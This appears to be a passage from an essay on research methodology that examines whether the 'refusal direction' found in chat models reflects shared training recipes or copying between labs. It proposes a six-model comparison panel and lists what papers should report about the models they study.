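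The company could avoid this by testing the monitor on the new model first. Trott considers a broader version of this argument, that automated tools will soon let researchers examine each model directly, so they will not need to generalise. Trott answers that researchers would still need an account of what makes two models alike to make sense of all the results. Testing a monitor on every new model is the right policy, but it does not help a developer who must choose a safety method before the model exists, or an outsider who cannot see inside a closed model.

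### Does the recipe persist because it works?

A more serious objection is that labs converged on the recipe because it works. On this view, a developer who departs from it gets a worse model and returns to it, so findings that depend on the recipe will continue to hold.

This is plausible for the parts of a recipe that raise a model's scores, but developers can keep other parts for other reasons. They might keep supervised fine-tuning because it prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and keep the habit of opening refusals with "I'm sorry" only because nobody bothers to change it. A recipe can also suit an organisation more than a model. Lambert said on Interconnects that the Allen Institute for AI kept its recipe for OLMo 3's reasoning model simple because building the model strained its organisational capacity.

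How long the regularity lasts depends partly on whether labs copied the recipe or developed it independently. If several labs developed it independently, another lab with the same aims will probably do so too. If they copied it from one source, they may all drop it when that source does.

Publication dates give some evidence of whether one lab borrowed a method from another. According to the summary on Interconnects, DeepSeek trained six specialists for V3.2 in December 2025 and combined them through supervised fine-tuning and a final reinforcement learning run. Xiaomi's model, which combined its specialists by on-policy distillation, appeared in January 2026. A month is probably too short for one team to have built its system from the other's paper. DeepSeek adopted on-policy distillation in V4, which came out in April, so it had time to borrow that step. Dates are not conclusive, because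 labs use methods before they publish them and researchers talk to each other.

Shared faults are better evidence of inheritance than shared strengths, because two teams may arrive at the same good method independently but are unlikely to make the same odd mistake. Milička describes Sydney, the distinctive and rather wilful character of Microsoft's first Bing chatbot. Microsoft spent several months subduing it, but users had already posted their conversations online. Models trained after April 2023 can reportedly play Sydney when prompted. No training objective would lead a second developer to invent the same character, so these models probably learned it from the transcripts. This evidence is informal, and a model that can imitate Sydney need not share any of its habits by default.

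Arbitrary details can be just as revealing. Chang and colleagues openly reused the Allen Institute's published post-training commands unchanged, and one of their random seed settings is the institute's own pair, 1 and 111. If two labs that claimed to have worked separately both reported those seeds, copying would be the obvious explanation. If one independent team in 1,000 would choose a given detail and a copier always reproduces it, a match favours copying by 1,000 to 1. But if eight independent teams in ten would put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, a match on that order favours copying by only 1.25 to 1.

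For refusal, the order of the stages is therefore weak evidence of copying. Identical template markers, which Qwen and Yi share, are strong evidence because many other markers would work equally well. Shared wording is stronger evidence than the order of the stages but weaker than identical markers. Anyone declining politely might write "I'm sorry", but "As an AI", one of Qwen's usual openings, is a less natural opening for a person. It may have come from another chatbot, though annotators told to write as an AI could also have produced it.

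This makes the objection more convincing for some causes of the refusal direction than for others. If the direction depends on the broad sequence of stages, it may well last as long as that sequence keeps working. If it depends on stock wording, a developer could remove it by editing a dataset. Meta had already limited the number of apologies in Llama 3's training data for reasons of tone.

### An audit of the refusal sample

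The size of the original refusal sample depends on what one counts.

| Counted by | Number | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 13 | from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters |
| Family | 5 | four Qwen, three Llama 2, two each of Llama 3, Yi and Gemma |
| Developer | 4 | five models from Meta, four from Alibaba, two each from Google and 01.AI |
| Alignment type | 2 | six with fine-tuning alone, seven with preference optimisation |
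| Chat template | 4 | Qwen and Yi share one |
| Release before ChatGPT | 0 | all thirteen came out in 2023 or 2024 |

Even for the claim about today's models, it matters whether we count models, families or developers as the independent unit. If a share f of chat models had no refusal direction, thirteen models picked at random would all have one with probability (1 − f)^13. This probability falls below 5 per cent when f passes about 0.21, so thirteen independent successes would make it unlikely that more than about a fifth of chat models lack a refusal direction. The limit rises to 45 per cent with five independent successes, one per family, and to 53 per cent with four, one per developer. All three figures assume random selection, but Arditi and colleagues chose popular models with published weights.

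Release dates are only a rough guide to the contents of a model's training data. According to Meta, Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, although some of its tuning data is as recent as July 2023. The three Llama 2 models developed a refusal direction without ChatGPT's answers in their pretraining data, so chatbot text in that data is not necessary for the direction, though it may have contributed to it in the other families.

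Besides a quirk of one model, one size or one template, the sample excludes preference training as a necessary cause, since six of the models had none. The remaining explanations are harder to remove:

- All thirteen models probably learned from written refusals that began in a few standard ways.
- Their post-training data may include text or judgements from other labs' models, as Llama 2's does.
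- Every model had to begin its answer immediately after a fixed marker.
- The researchers measured all of them with the same requests, which differ in topic as well as in whether a model should refuse.
- The training objective may produce the direction whatever the recipe.

Newer studies have started to count independent cases more carefully. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also tests thirteen checkpoints, but groups them into five lineages, each with a base model and at least one model post-trained from it, so that models can be compared before and after post-training within each lineage. Five is still too high a count of independent cases, because Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1's base model and the Allen Institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2. This connects three of the lineages and leaves only Qwen and Mistral separate, as far as anyone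 outside the companies knows.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) states that its models are "not independent draws", because they share pretraining text, distillation ancestry and similar recipes. It reports how many models agree and how each model's answers shift between conditions, rather than treating the models as a random sample. A shift within one model is easier to interpret than a difference between models, because the model's history is the same in both conditions.

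### A panel of six models

A researcher who wants to know why chat models have a refusal direction could learn more from six well-chosen models than from thirteen popular ones. One would be a reference model, made with the usual recipe from a base model whose training data is published. Each of the others would differ from it in one respect, to test one rival explanation.

| Model | How it differs from the reference | Rival explanation it tests |
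|---|---|---|
| Reference | usual recipe, documented base | the search itself does not work on this kind of model |
| Older text | pretraining text from before ChatGPT | the direction comes from chatbot answers on the web |
| Human-made data | people write and judge all the post-training data | the direction comes from another lab's model |
| Other safety method | safe completions replace stock refusals | the direction comes from imitating standard refusals |
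| Other template | each reply opens with a fixed neutral sentence | the direction only marks a choice the model must make at the first word |
| Second seed | different random numbers | the result is a matter of chance |

OLMo 2 1B would make a convenient reference because Chang and colleagues have already shown that outsiders can run its recipe, which uses 866,138 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 378,301 preference pairs for DPO. However, the Allen Institute built those pairs around its own fine-tuned model, so they fit other models less closely, and the same recipe trains each base model slightly differently.

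For a model trained on older text, Pythia is the obvious choice, since its pretraining data is public and predates ChatGPT. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a more extreme option, TypewriterLM, a base model trained only on text written before 1913. The researchers lightly tuned two versions to follow instructions, trying to keep them close to the historical language. A test of refusal would need new requests, because text from before 1913 should contain nothing about computer viruses, though it could cover poison and burglary. Anyone using the tuned versions would also have to check who wrote the tuning data. The name of one of the two sets, History-SelfInstruct, suggests that a language model wrote some of it, as one did for Alpaca.

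Human-made data is the hardest condition to meet, because a developer can document its data fully and still use other labs' models to produce it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The conversational version used some preference pairs judged by a GPT model. The nearest existing alternatives are the RL-Zero models, OLMo 3 versions whose only post-training was reinforcement learning. If another lab's model rewarded them for declining harmful requests, that lab's preferences would still enter their training through the reward. Their post-training would also include no written refusals, so they differ from the reference in two ways.

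Testing the other safety method requires a new training run, because OpenAI has not released its controlled pair of models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason about a safety policy, is a partial substitute. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a refusal direction influences this model, but its training data is not public.

The template condition changes more than the markers, since the thirteen models already used four different sets. In all of them, the answer begins right after the last marker. Inserting a fixed sentence there, such as "Here is my reply.", would postpone the decision whether to refuse. If the direction appeared before that sentence and still controlled refusal, it would reflect more than the choice of the first word.

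A second seed is better used for a new pretraining run than for repeating the post-training, because the pretraining seed had much more effect on which jailbreaks worked in experiments by Chang and colleagues. Two seeds would expose a very unstable result but give only a rough idea of the normal variation. *Similar Models Learn Differently* used three seeds to confirm that its branches differed under DPO. Those branches had looked alike after supervised fine-tuning, so researchers should test the finished models.

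If only the safe-completion model lacked a direction that accounts for most of its refusals, imitation of standard refusals would become the leading explanation. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* already provides some evidence for this explanation in one small model. If all six models had such a direction, several versions of the recipe explanation would become much less likely. The researcher would still need matched requests such as those of Son and colleagues, since a flaw in the requests could affect all six models.

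A researcher who can train only one new model should combine several differences in it, such as older text, human-written answers and safe completions. If a direction still appears, that would be evidence against several rival explanations at once. If none appears, the researcher would not know which difference was responsible, and it would then be worth training a separate model for each.

*Represented but misread* (2026) comes close to this design for a different question, how post-training changes the way models use what they represent. It studies six base models from four developers, and includes OLMo and Apertus models because their training data is public and their developers released checkpoints after each stage. It follows one OLMo 3 base into a reasoning version, a conversational version and a version with no supervised fine-tuning. All six base models are newer than ChatGPT, so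 a similar study of refusal would still need a base model from before ChatGPT.

### What a paper should report about its models

Readers can check a sample of models only if the paper describes it. The table lists the facts that matter most for judging whether models are independent. It also shows how much of this an outside researcher can learn about closed models, which people can use only through a company's service.

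| Fact to report | Why it matters | For closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, with the date of download or use | models can change under the same name | approximate version and date only |
| System prompt, chat template and sampling settings | each can change whether a model refuses | mostly hidden |
| Base model and earlier checkpoints | two models may share weights | usually undisclosed |
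| Pretraining data and its end date | the data may contain chatbot answers | data hidden, date sometimes stated |
| Post-training stages, and any outside models that wrote, filtered or judged data | two models may share a recipe or a teacher | no full account |
| Source and wording of the refusals | stock phrases may shape the direction | policy sometimes public, examples not |
| Number of training runs | a result may be due to chance | unobtainable |

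In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain why these gaps limit what a study can conclude. A company may update a closed model without notice, and results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. A company may also withdraw a model, so nobody can repeat the study. Hidden prompts and filters make it impossible to tell whether a refusal came from the model or the software around it. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for showing that a behaviour exists, but not for studying internal mechanisms, because outsiders cannot access the activations.

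Published weights solve most of these problems but do not reveal the training data. Even the data's cut-off date can be missing. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cut-off dates with the models' self-reported dates and its own estimates. It lists no stated date for Amazon's Nova models or for a version of DeepSeek-V3 whose weights are public. That DeepSeek model's self-reported cut-off was September 2023, while the benchmark's estimate was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's self-reported cut-off was April 2024, nine months earlier than the date Anthropic states. Asking the model is therefore a poor substitute for documentation, and a paper that cannot establish the date should record it as unknown.

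Developers of closed models can run some tests that outsiders cannot. OpenAI could look for a refusal direction in its controlled pair and publish the result without releasing either model's weights, much as Anthropic published its introspection tests on Claude. Other researchers could not check the result, but it would be the first direct comparison of refusal training and safe-completion training on this question.
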